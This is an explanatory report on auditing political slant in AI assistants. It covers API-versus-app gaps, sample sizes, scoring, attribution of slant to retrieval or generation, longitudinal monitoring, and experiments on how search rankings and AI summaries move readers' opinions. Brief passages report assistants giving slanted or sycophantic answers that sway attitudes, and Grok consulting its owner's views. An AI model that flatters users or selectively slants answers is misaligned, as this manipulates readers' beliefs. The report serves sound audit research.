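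In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) asked seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same questions from nine standard tests, five times through the app and five times through the API. They turned off memory, opened a fresh browser for each run and submitted both requests within seconds of each other. The API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average and varied slightly less from run to run.

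Some gaps are much larger than the average. On a test of whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API than in the app. On BBQ, the set of questions about stereotypes, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lost to it in the app (90.8% to 93.9%). Someone who used the API scores to choose the less biased model for app users would have picked the wrong one.

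The app's hidden system prompt might explain why its answers differ from the API's, so Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating copies of these prompts to their API requests. The API answers then varied about as much as the app's, but the accuracy gap barely changed. Its absolute size went from 6.5 points to 6.4 across the five systems with available prompts. Changing the settings for randomness and reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either. The companies don't disclose exactly which version of a model each app runs, so part of the gap may come from comparing two different models.

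ChatGPT and the API version of the same model differ even more in their sources than in their answers. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 test questions to both, three times each, using ChatGPT without logging in. With web search on, only 4% of the cited pages appeared in both sets of answers. An audit of sources through the API would therefore have covered pages that ChatGPT's users hardly ever saw. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, reaches the same conclusion about the sources that shoppers see.

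Their design also separates the effect of access from chance. On BBQ without search, two API runs disagreed on 8.9% of questions and two app runs on 10%, while an API run and an app run disagreed on 13%. Only about three points of that 13% come from the change of access, but an auditor who compared just one API run with one app run would have attributed all of it to the app.

No fixed correction can turn API results into app results, because the direction of the difference can change with search. On SafetyBench, a set of safety questions, the app was less accurate than the API with search off (85.9% against 88.5%) and more accurate with search on (84.4% against 80.6%). A platform's app and website may also need to be treated separately. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that the two used different sources, with the smallest difference at DeepSeek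 and the largest at Qwen.

### Questions, controls and the person asking

To locate the step that made an answer one-sided, the auditor puts the same question to two versions of the system and compares the pair of answers. To test the effect of wording, the auditor runs a paired test instead. In both cases, the auditor should finalize the questions before seeing any answers, because it is tempting to keep only the questions whose answers show a slant.

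Some of the questions should be controls. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) followed 12 models through the 2024 US presidential campaign. They asked some questions whose answers might change with the news, such as who would win, and others whose answers shouldn't, such as how the election works. They also asked 32 questions on unrelated subjects, including school mathematics and medicine. If answers to all three kinds of question change on the same day, the news is an unlikely cause, and the auditor should look for a change in the model or in the software that collects the answers.

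Personalisation can mislead an auditor who spends a week asking about rent control from one account, because the earlier questions may shape later answers. A new account avoids this problem, but its answers may not represent what most users see, because most users have a history. Cen and colleagues tested a crude form of personalisation by adding sentences such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" to their questions. Every model they examined responded to some extent, Gemini models most and GPT models least. Few people describe themselves to a chatbot this way, but a saved memory could supply the same information without the user typing it.

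Clean accounts are better for locating a step because they keep personalisation the same in every version. The auditor can then measure personalisation separately by giving two accounts different invented histories and asking both the same questions. A clean account is not perfectly anonymous, since the company may recognise the browser or the connection. In 2024, Cen and colleagues avoided chatbot apps altogether because usage limits were tight and they would have had to create new accounts every day to keep earlier chats from affecting later ones.

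### How many questions to ask

Each pair gives one difference, the score of one answer minus the score of the other. The number of pairs an auditor needs is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, a measure of how widely they spread, and *d* is the smallest average difference worth detecting. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. With *s* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, the formula gives (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.1)² = 14² = 196 pairs. Halving *d* to 0.05 raises the number to 784. A trial with about 30 questions gives a rough value for *s*.

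Encarnación and colleagues used a similar calculation to plan their study and found that each test needed at least 197 questions to detect a small difference in accuracy. Their final samples were 198 and 203, so they had little room to detect anything smaller.

The 196 pairs should come from 196 different questions, because asking one question 196 times would give a precise result only for that question. Some repetition is still necessary to measure the ordinary variation between runs. In the ChatGPT study, up to 21% of questions got inconsistent answers over three identical runs. Setting a model's randomness to zero doesn't remove this variation, since Cen and colleagues did that and still saw answers vary from day to day.

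However, repeating every question takes more answers than adding new questions to reach the same precision. Suppose the standard deviation of 0.5 combines real variation between questions (0.3) with chance variation between runs (0.4), since √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Averaging three runs of each version reduces the chance part to 0.23 and the total to 0.38, so 113 questions are enough, but they require 339 answers per version instead of 196. If good questions are easy to write, the auditor does better to write more of them and repeat only a sample.

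### Scoring the answers

The auditor can score the answers for lean in the same way as the retrieved articles, using arguments in place of articles. Running 196 questions through four versions of the system produces 784 answers before any repeats, so most auditors will want a model to do the scoring.

A scoring model may share the slant of the model it is judging, especially if both come from the same company, and would then score that slant near zero. The scorer is also hard to check because people disagree with one another. When Lai and colleagues asked annotators whether each of 594 facts was likely to sway a reader, agreement was only moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their automated detector agreed with the majority verdict at 0.45, a little better than the roughly 0.35 at which one annotator's verdicts matched those of the others.

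The amount of bias such a detector finds also depends on the chosen cut-off. Lai and colleagues flagged a fact if its estimated probability of bias was at least 0.30. A cut-off of 0.25 would have flagged about a third more facts, and 0.35 about a sixth fewer. Comparisons between two versions of a system are safer than absolute figures, because the same cut-off applies to both.

The auditor can check the scores in several inexpensive ways. People can score about 100 answers without knowing which version produced them, and a second company's model can score every answer. The auditor can also rewrite some answers with the sides swapped, so that every argument for a rent cap becomes an equally strong one against it. The scores should then change sign but stay the same size. If they don't, the scorer is biased.

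An auditor who collects only part of an answer can't score the rest. To save money, Cen and colleagues stopped each answer after 128 tokens. Many answers from models with web search began by restating the question and reached the limit before answering it, so they looked more alike than the full answers would have.

### Replacing one step at a time

Suppose the auditor can replace the retrieved sources with a balanced set, and the answering model with a reference model. Balanced here means whatever the auditor's chosen standard of fairness requires. The auditor puts the same questions to all four combinations and gets these invented averages, where a positive score leans right:

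| Sources | Answering model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| As deployed | As deployed | +0.30 |
| Balanced set | As deployed | +0.10 |
| As deployed | Reference model | +0.22 |
| Balanced set | Reference model | 0 |

Replacing the sources first removes 0.20 of the 0.30 slant, and then replacing the model removes the other 0.10. In the opposite order, replacing the model removes 0.08 and replacing the sources removes 0.22. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the auditor averages the results for each step, which game theorists call a Shapley value. Retrieval contributes (0.20 + 0.22) / 2 = 0.21 and generation contributes (0.10 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.09, which add up to the full 0.30.

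If each difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, then with 196 questions any gap between two rows has a margin of error of about 0.07. The effect of the sources is well outside that margin. The model's effect of 0.08 is barely outside it, and the disagreement of 0.02 between the two orders could easily be due to chance.

Averaging can also hide how the steps combine. Suppose slanted sources alone or a slanted model alone would produce the full +0.30. Replacing either one leaves the score unchanged and replacing both brings it to 0, so each step's average effect is 0.15. A company that saw only the averages might repair its retriever, expecting to halve the slant, and find no change. Neumann and Singh borrow the image of a blended soup for such systems, in which a bad taste may come from a combination of ingredients. The auditor should publish all four scores so that the company can see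 what repairing one step would achieve.

The results also depend on the replacements. A reference model has its own slant, and the retriever's share might change with a different one, so it makes sense to run the test with two reference models. Replacing "retrieval" is similarly ambiguous. Kim and colleagues tested 240 combinations of retrievers and models, and they note that a retriever's measured slant always includes the slant of the collection it searches. To separate the two, the auditor has to try the same retriever on a second collection.

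Each added step doubles the number of versions of the system, so two steps need four versions, three need eight and five need 32. It is more practical to begin with two broad groups, such as everything before the answering model and the model itself, and then divide whichever group contributes more.

*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) gives good evidence that replacing the documents and replacing the model both matter. It changed each separately. Every model showed more gender bias when given documents containing stereotypes and less when given documents that went against them. Using a larger or better-trained model did not prevent this, but the size of the effect varied between models, which an auditor who replaced only the documents would have missed.

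To build the balanced set, the auditor can re-rank the candidates the retriever has already found, as Zhao and colleagues did. Someone with access only to the app can try a rougher version by turning search off, pasting a balanced set of articles into the question and comparing the answer with the usual one. The model may treat pasted text differently from search results, so the auditor should also paste in the articles the assistant normally finds. If those don't reproduce the usual slant, the comparison isn't reliable.

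### PoliFrameQA and its fixed set of articles

Lai and colleagues tested models on PoliFrameQA, a set of 1,907 questions, each with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. Each article contains enough to answer the question by itself. Every model receives the same three articles, so differences between the models' answers come from the models and not from retrieval.

GPT-4o mini first answered each question three times, using one article each time. Software split these reference answers into about 71,400 short factual statements. It then sorted out the facts that only one article's answer contained and flagged those whose selection or emphasis might sway a reader, about 5,200 in all. To score a new answer, the software splits it up in the same way and counts the matches:

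Coverage = |U ∩ A| / |U|

BiasRatio = |B ∩ A| / |A|

SBias(k) = |B(k) ∩ A| / |B(k)|

A is the set of facts in the new answer, U is the set of unflagged reference facts, and B is the set of flagged reference facts. B(k) contains the flagged facts from position *k*, which is left, centre or right. Bars around a set mean the number of facts in it, and ∩ means the facts that two sets share.

Suppose a question has 20 unflagged facts and four flagged ones, two from the left and two from the right. A new answer contains 12 facts, of which nine match unflagged facts and two match the flagged facts from the right. Its coverage is 9/20 = 0.45 and its bias ratio is 2/12 = 0.17. It repeats both flagged facts from the right and neither from the left, so SBias is 1 for the right and 0 for the left. The bias ratio alone wouldn't show which side the flagged facts came from.

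On 500 of the questions, the researchers tried several remedies with two small models:

| Remedy | Llama 2 7B, coverage | Llama 2 7B, bias ratio | Qwen2 7B, coverage | Qwen2 7B, bias ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.447 | 0.079 | 0.540 | 0.100 |
| Explaining left, centre and right in the prompt | 0.437 | 0.070 | 0.448 | 0.071 |
| A short instruction to be neutral | 0.437 | 0.067 | 0.428 | 0.067 |
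| Training with a reward for less biased answers | 0.404 | 0.064 | Not tried | Not tried |
| Training directly on pairs of better and worse answers | 0.228 | 0.026 | 0.206 | 0.024 |

Every remedy lowered both the bias ratio and coverage. The last remedy cut the bias ratio by two thirds or more, but it also cut coverage by about half or more. Lai and colleagues conclude that the remedies worked mostly by shortening the answers, not by filtering out slanted facts. A company that advertised only the fall in the bias ratio would be hiding the loss of coverage.

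SBias supports the second half of that conclusion, because in four of the seven cases the answers repeated a larger share of the flagged facts from all three positions than before. But this makes the first half harder to understand. If a shorter answer repeats as many flagged facts as a longer one, those facts should make up more of the answer, and the bias ratio should rise. Shortening alone doesn't easily explain why the ratio fell. Anyone who uses these measures should also publish the number of facts per answer.

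The evidence that models favour one position is weak. In the main test, all four ranked models repeated a larger share of the flagged facts from the right than from the centre, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but no single model's gap was statistically significant. Llama 2's gap could plausibly be anywhere from −1.3 to +7.5 points. Articles contributed fewer than one flagged fact each on average, so the 1,907 questions provide less information about these gaps than one might expect.

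The articles were also always in the same order, with the left first and the right last, so a model that relied more on whatever it read last would have seemed to favour the right. Shuffling the order would separate the effect of position from that of political leaning. The largest model in the study had 72 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test frontier models, so the results may not apply to the assistants most people use.

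### When the system changes during the audit

A company can change its product without changing the model's name. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tracked how strongly models supported a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the website. Three months later, the API score was still 75, but the website score had fallen almost to zero. An auditor who tested only the API would have missed the change, and the November website result would have been out of date within three months.

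A change to the system during the audit can also corrupt a replacement test. If the auditor runs the deployed system in the first week and the version with balanced sources in the third, an update in the second week will look like an effect of the sources. Running all the versions at the same time, question by question, avoids this. Asking a small set of control questions every day will show whether the system changed.

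On most days from 23 July to 12 November 2024, Cen and colleagues asked the models in the MIT election study more than 12,000 questions. They gathered more than 16 million responses at a cost of about $33,500, according to Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*. To follow so many responses, they converted each one into a vector and measured its distance from the average of that model's answers to that question. A lasting jump in the distance meant that something had changed.

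Jumps occurred on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The last affected GPT-4o on the day OpenAI moved it to a new version, which shows that the method can detect a real update. The other two had no clear explanation. The 3 September jump appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once, and the changes were often slight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, began to open some of its refusals with an apology.

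Two rival companies are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day, and the Claude models had dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed. The researchers' own software could also be the cause. They switched to a new version of Perplexity's model on 3 September, so they were changing their setup at about that time. The study doesn't confirm this explanation, but a dated log of every change to the collection software would have made it easy to check.

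*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a monitoring system that tracks refusals rather than slant. Every two weeks, it asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. The researchers saved a fixed version of each page, so later edits to Wikipedia can't change the results.

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, the share of pages on Israel's global image that GPT-4.1 refused rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's share did not increase. Early in September, GPT-5's refusals of pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's then rose to 30%. OpenAI had announced no change in its handling of abortion. These percentages reflect small counts, since each topic had only about ten pages and GPT-5's rise on abortion came from two of them.

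To check the abortion result, Dai and colleagues sent some of the pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12, but never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. The rise was therefore probably real. The check also showed that the regular monitoring can miss refusals. GPT-4.1 refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times out of 100, although the scheduled runs had recorded no refusal. The figures for Israel come from single runs and would need the same repeated testing before anyone could rely on them.

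Both projects used APIs, so neither can show when the apps changed. Chara Podimata, who co-wrote the election study, told Kulp that such research should become standard at every US election. Repeating it in the public apps too would show whether voters saw the same changes.

### What another auditor needs

There are two ways to repeat an audit. Another auditor can score the saved answers again, which tests the original scoring, or can put the questions to the system again, which tests whether the finding still holds. The second is often impossible for the exact system in the report, because the company has since replaced it. The saved answers are then the only evidence left, so the auditor should publish them in full. A report that someone else can repeat contains:

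- the product, the subscription plan and the way in (app, website or API), with the model name it displayed and the time of every answer
- the language, location and device, the state of the account and its memory, and whether search was on
- every question word for word, including those the auditor dropped and the reason for dropping them
- the system prompt and settings for any API test, and the comparison showing how closely it matched the app
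- every answer from every run, with the searches and copies of the sources where the auditor could get them
- the chosen standard of fairness, the scoring instructions, the exact version of any scoring model and its agreement with people
- the planned number of questions, the difference it was meant to detect and the margin of error for each result
- what replaced each step, the score of every combination and a list of the steps the auditor could not replace
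- the results for the control questions and a dated log of changes to the auditor's own software

Cen and colleagues published their questions and answers, and Wang and colleagues released the program they used to question the apps. Another auditor may not be free to use such a program, because a company's terms of service may restrict automated use of its app. The report should state which terms applied and whether the company gave permission.

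## Estimating how far selection moves readers

An audit can show whether an assistant's answers on rent control lean to one side and which step causes the lean, but not whether those answers change readers' minds. Testing that requires an experiment that randomly assigns readers to different selections of viewpoints. Most such experiments have used search engines, which raised the same problem long before AI answers existed.

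### Rankings and undecided voters

In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), Epstein and Robertson report five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. They conclude that biased search rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more.

Participants read short biographies of the candidates, chose one, and then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine with 30 real results about the election. One group saw the pages most favourable to one candidate first, and another saw the results in reverse order. Participants then chose again. Because everyone could open all 30 results, the experiments measure the effect of order, not omission.

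In the first four experiments, Americans chose between the candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election, whom few of them knew. The participants in the fifth were Indians who had not yet voted in their country's 2014 election, and they were divided into three groups, one for each main candidate.

The 20% is not a change in vote share. The researchers call their measure vote manipulation power, or VMP:

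VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of people who chose the favoured candidate before searching, and x′ is the number afterwards. Suppose 100 people see results that favour candidate A, and A's support rises from 50 to 60. The VMP is 10/50 = 20%, but A's share rose by 10 percentage points. If A had gone from 10 supporters to 15, the VMP would be 50%, even though A gained only five votes.

Epstein (2023), in *America’s Digital Shield*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, reprints the paper with its vote counts, which allow anyone to work out the change in share:

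| Experiment | People in the slanted groups | Chose the favoured candidate before | After | VMP | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, San Diego | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22 points |
| 2, San Diego | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 28 points |
| 3, San Diego | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16 points |
| 4, US, online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 19 points |
| 5, India | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 4 points |

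These are large effects for a few minutes of reading, except in India, the only experiment run while a real election was in progress. The Indian result falls short of the 20% in the paper's summary. The researchers get it to 19.8% by leaving out 56 people who moved away from the favoured candidate. Dropping people because they responded the wrong way would raise the figure in any experiment. The researchers argue that a search company could learn who these people are and not send them slanted results, but the company would have to know in advance how each person will react.

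Even Epstein's group has reported the percentages loosely. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the series, describes the 2015 result as a shift in the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters". The 80% was the VMP for moderate Republicans in experiment 4, while across the whole experiment the favoured candidates gained 19 voters in every 100.

Few participants seemed to notice the slant. In experiment 3 the researchers put one opposing result in third place, and nobody reported any bias. But they only asked whether anything about the rankings "bothered" people, and they accept that the question probably missed some who noticed.

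### Answer boxes and voice assistants

An AI's answer is more like a single reply than a list of links. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested two older kinds of single reply on 1,736 Americans, again with Australian candidates.

The first experiment placed an answer box above search results that favoured the same candidate. The VMP was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. People who saw the box opened fewer results, 3.4 on average instead of 4.3.

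In the second, the results alternated between the candidates and only the box favoured one of them. The VMP was 38.6% among 119 people, but their ratings of the candidates' likeability and trustworthiness didn't shift significantly towards the favoured one. The box's wording may explain this. One version began "Julia Gillard is the better candidate", so people may simply have followed the recommendation.

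The third experiment used a simulated voice assistant. The VMP was 43.8% after one answer, 59.5% after four and 65.8% after six. For each question, the researchers wrote one answer and made a second version by swapping the candidates' names. In one version, Scott Morrison wanted closer ties with the United States and Bill Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. In the other, their positions were reversed. The experiment therefore measured how people react to assertions about politicians they have never heard of. An assistant that selects among accurate facts is more constrained, so its effect could well be smaller.

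### Replications and the limits of the laboratory

The basic result has held up in repeated tests. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reports three more experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries, and the replication gave a shift of 39.0%. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) tested opinions on issues instead of candidates, and excluded people with strong beliefs about those issues. The equivalent of VMP was 25.0% for artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for whether people are born gay. On artificial intelligence, the number of people supporting the favoured view rose from 124 to 155 out of 246, a gain of 13 percentage points.

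Epstein and Li cite 15 works as full or partial replications, but at least eight come from Epstein's own group. Repeating experiments with the same mock search engine makes a fluke unlikely, but it can't reveal a problem they all share. Three features of the design could make the effects larger than they would be outside the laboratory.

One objection is that the candidates were unfamiliar. In experiment 4, the vote manipulation power (VMP) was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew more. Epstein and Robertson ran the Indian experiment partly to answer this objection, with voters who rated their familiarity with the candidates at about 8 out of 10. They still found an effect, but it was less than a third as large as in experiment 4. Familiarity may not fully explain the smaller effect, because the country, the number of candidates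 and the campaign also differed.

Another limitation is that the experiments took place in a single session. Participants chose again minutes after reading, and the researchers accept that the effect may be temporary. They speculate that weeks of slanted results would make it stronger and more stable, as repeated advertising does for brand preferences. The voice assistant's rising figures fit that idea, and *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, another paper in the series, reports larger shifts as exposures accumulate. But even a shift that grows with repeated exposure could fade before election day.

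Participants also had no competing sources while they searched. Epstein and Robertson reply that a campaign can answer a rival's advertisement but not a search ranking, because one company handles most searches in many countries. A campaign would therefore struggle to correct the ranking itself, but voters can still hear the other side on television or from their families, as the Indian participants presumably did.

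These limits matter most when someone turns a laboratory percentage into votes. For a two-way race, Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that rankings could overturn:

W = i × u × VMP

Here i is the share of voters with internet access and u is the share of those who are undecided. With the paper's example values of 80%, 10% and 25%, W is 2%. Replacing the 25% with India's 10.6% lowers W to about 0.8%. The formula assumes that all the undecided voters with internet access see the slanted results and that nothing else offsets the effect.

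Epstein testified that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. His institute records real search results on volunteers' computers, which is a good way to measure slant. But the experiments tested rankings that researchers had arranged from the most favourable page to the least. To convert recorded slant into votes, he would also need to know who saw the results, how much a weaker slant moves people and how long the change lasts.

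### What people choose for themselves

Robertson later led a study of real searches, *Users choose to engage with more partisan news* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023). It compared the links Google showed people (exposure) with the links they followed (engagement). According to Northeastern University, the data included 102,114 search results from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 from 418 people in 2020.

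In both years, the news people followed was more partisan than the news Google had shown them. Their politics were only weakly and inconsistently related to what appeared in their results, but more consistently related to what they chose to open. Nature Asia reports that unreliable news was also rarer in the results than among the links people followed, and that this gap was widest among strongly right-wing users. According to Tech Policy Press, the researchers concluded that Google Search contributed little to people's reading of unreliable news compared with other routes, such as going directly to a favourite site.

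This doesn't contradict the ranking experiments, because the study measured what people read, not what they believed, and Google may not have been showing anyone a strongly slanted list. The study does show that people given a list of links do much of the selecting themselves. A reader who gets a finished answer has less chance to do that. The answer may summarise an opposing article that a partisan would have skipped, or omit it and give them no chance to choose it.

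People's search terms also tend to match their beliefs, and Leung and Urminsky tested how the resulting pages affect those beliefs. They randomly assigned 1,658 people to one of two opposite Google searches, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", then asked for their opinions.

The differences below are in standard deviations so that results from different rating scales can be compared. If two groups differ by 0.5 standard deviations, a random person from the group with the more favourable average would hold a more favourable view than a random person from the other group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

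| Topic | Difference between opposite searches |
|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 |
| Caffeine and health | 1.08 |
| Bitcoin and society | 0.69 |
| Future gas prices | 0.54 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 0.50 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 |

Typing a slanted phrase might itself have influenced people, so the researchers gave 251 others differently worded caffeine searches that all led to the same balanced results. Beliefs didn't differ by wording, so the pages were responsible rather than the phrase.

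The pages could also influence a small decision. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those assigned to search for caffeine's benefits took home a caffeinated energy drink, compared with 36% of those assigned to search for its risks.

ChatGPT's answers to opposite questions had a similar effect on 774 people, although each answer acknowledged the other side. The difference was about 0.5 for gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. (The paper gives 0.1 for caffeine but calls it highly significant, which is implausible with so few people per topic, so the 0.1 may be a misprint.)

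### What happened when the results were broader

Leung and Urminsky then tried to weaken the link between people's beliefs before and after a search. Asking people to run a second search didn't help, but asking them beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search roughly halved the gap between the benefits and risks groups, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

Changing the search results shifted people's views more than asking them to do a second search. In the study of age and thinking ability, people who got results for their own query gave an average rating of 3.28, where a higher number means a more positive view of ageing, and those who got broader results averaged 3.88. In a version with 793 people and two chatbots, the average was 3.40 with the chatbot told to give the most relevant answer and 3.98 with the one told to cover several perspectives.

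Leung and Urminsky call this change belief updating, but it doesn't show that people became more accurate. The broader results made people more positive about ageing, and whether that brought them closer to the truth depends on the evidence about ageing. Leung and Urminsky chose topics on which people were open to persuasion, and expect weaker effects where opinions are strong.

Another of their experiments suggests that a slanted selection can have an effect even when it doesn't change anyone's opinion. They asked 751 people about caffeine before and after a search. Each extra point on the first rating went with 0.64 extra points on the second when people used their own search terms, and 0.55 when they used a balanced term. People's own searches therefore helped keep their opinions where they had started. An auditor who looked only for changes of opinion would miss this effect.

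### AI summaries on a results page

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that most closely resembles an AI system selecting facts. The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance and showed 2,004 American adults a mock search results page on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food.

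Every page had 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote each summary from those 12 results and was instructed to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary therefore added no information, and participants could read the other side on the same page.

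Participants then answered questions on six-point scales. The table shows how far their average answers differed from those of people who saw no summary, in the direction the summary favoured.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 points | 0.40 points |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 points |
| Support for a related policy | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 points |

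The summaries moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. The gap between people who saw opposite summaries was therefore about half a standard deviation, much the same as for most of the ChatGPT topics. Only the summaries of harms significantly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported. The summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either, which the overall tests don't reveal because they were significant for both outcomes.

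Where a summary appeared on the page mattered less than whether it appeared at all. Moving it from the middle to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.26 points for harms, which was significant, and 0.15 points for benefits, which was not. The move made no significant difference to intentions or policy support. An auditor therefore shouldn't dismiss a slanted summary because it appears halfway down the page.

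The page was a still image with invented web addresses, so nobody could open the articles. With working links, people might have relied less on the summary, or they might not have bothered to open them, like those who opened fewer results when they saw an answer box. Xu and colleagues asked their questions right after people saw the page, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (August 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on attitudes toward ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. The experiment randomly assigned people to information for or against the system, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic (user-flattering) tone. The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes. Sycophancy had a smaller but significant effect of its own, so an auditor who scores only facts and sources will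 miss part of an answer's influence.

People who had already come across ranked-choice voting were less affected by both. This fits the stronger ranking effects among people who knew little about the candidates. It also partly fits the results of Xu and colleagues. Their summaries of benefits moved people most when the topic was unfamiliar, but their summaries of harms showed no such pattern for attitudes.

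The two studies have conflicting results on trust in AI. Prior trust made people less susceptible to slanted information about ranked-choice voting, but in the health experiment, people who trusted AI more were generally more affected by the summaries. Xu and colleagues measured trust after people had seen the page, so a convincing summary may have raised it. Until someone resolves this conflict, an auditor has no good basis for assuming that sceptical users are safe from being swayed.

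### From a measured slant to real readers

Suppose an audit finds that an assistant's answers on rent control have an average lean score of +0.30, when the chosen standard is 0. The summaries in the health experiment were entirely one-sided, which would be a score of +1 or −1, and moved attitudes by about 0.26 standard deviations. If the effect is proportional to the slant, which none of these experiments tested, the assistant would move its readers' attitudes by about 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.08 standard deviations.

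That shift is too small for any one reader to notice. But if readers were evenly divided and most had views near the middle, it would move about three in every 100 from opposing rent control to supporting it, or the reverse. If one resident in ten asked the assistant, about three in every 1,000 residents of the city would change sides. That could matter in a very close referendum if the change lasted until the vote.

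The estimate could be too high or too low. The real effect may be smaller because tenants and landlords know more about rents than most people know about raw milk, and they also hear about rents from neighbours and local news. It may be larger for someone who asks the assistant about housing every week and never opens a link. People who word their questions to suit their own side may also get answers with a very different slant from the one the auditor measured with neutral questions.

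An auditor can reasonably report the likely direction of the effect, a rough range for its size, and which readers are most at risk, probably those new to the subject. The auditor shouldn't multiply a VMP by the number of voters. A small estimated effect also shouldn't excuse the slant, because an assistant can fail a standard of fairness even if no one changes their mind.

A better estimate would come from an experiment with the assistant's own answers. An auditor who has replaced the assistant's sources with a balanced set already has both versions of each answer. One group of people reads the deployed version, another reads the balanced one, and both give their opinions before reading, right after and a month later. Detecting a difference of 0.08 standard deviations takes about 2,500 people in each group. Xu and colleagues paid each participant $1 for a session of about five minutes. At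 that rate, the first session would cost about $5,000 before fees. The session a month later would add to that, and the auditor should recruit extra people at the start because some won't come back.

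## Choosing what to disclose, and to whom

Someone who asks an assistant about rent control may want to know within a few seconds whether the answer leaves out one side. An auditor may spend weeks on the same question and need every search the assistant ran. If a company published everything, few readers would open the record, and the record would expose other users' questions. The company therefore must decide what to show beside each answer, what to publish once, and what to give only to people who have agreed to protect it.

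| Option | Who can use it | What it reveals | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label naming the model that answered | Everyone | A switch by a router or fallback | Cheap, but reveals nothing about sources |
| Visible searches | Readers and auditors | Slanted or missing queries | Queries may contain details from saved memories |
| List of pages read but not cited | Mostly auditors | Evidence the model had and may have ignored | Omits pages the search never found |
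| Published system prompt | Everyone, though mostly researchers read it | Written rules | Omits habits from training, and helps people get around the rules |
| Source ratings beside citations | Readers | An outlet's leaning or reliability, in the rater's view | Gives the rater influence, and most cited sites have no rating |
| User control over sources or routing | The person asking | How the answer changes with the setting | Takes effort, and people may pick only their own side |
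| Logs for accredited auditors | A few vetted people | Each recorded step, across many users | Privacy risks, storage, and a public that has to trust the auditor |
| Signed proof of which model ran | Auditors and business customers | Whether the agreed model ran | Engineering work, and no information about sources |

Visible searches probably reveal the most for the least effort. They are how users caught Grok looking up Elon Musk's opinions.

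A list of pages an assistant read but did not cite helps show whether a one-sided answer came from the search or from the model that wrote the answer. Suppose an assistant opens eight articles on rent control, four on each side, and cites only the four that oppose it. The citations alone suggest a one-sided search. The full list shows that the search found both sides, so the company should examine the answering model before changing the retriever. There may be a good reason for leaving out an article, such as outdated figures, so the company should treat the list as a starting point for investigation.

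User control also works as a test, because anyone can change one setting and compare the answers. But it may not make people's reading more balanced. In Robertson and colleagues' study of real Google searches, people chose more partisan news than Google had shown them.

Logs are the only option that lets an auditor examine what many real users received, but they may be deleted before an audit begins. For Claude Fable 5 and similar models, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days for safety purposes, then deletes it in almost all cases. An auditor who arrived two months after an election would find almost nothing. Keeping logs can also deter outside testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions.

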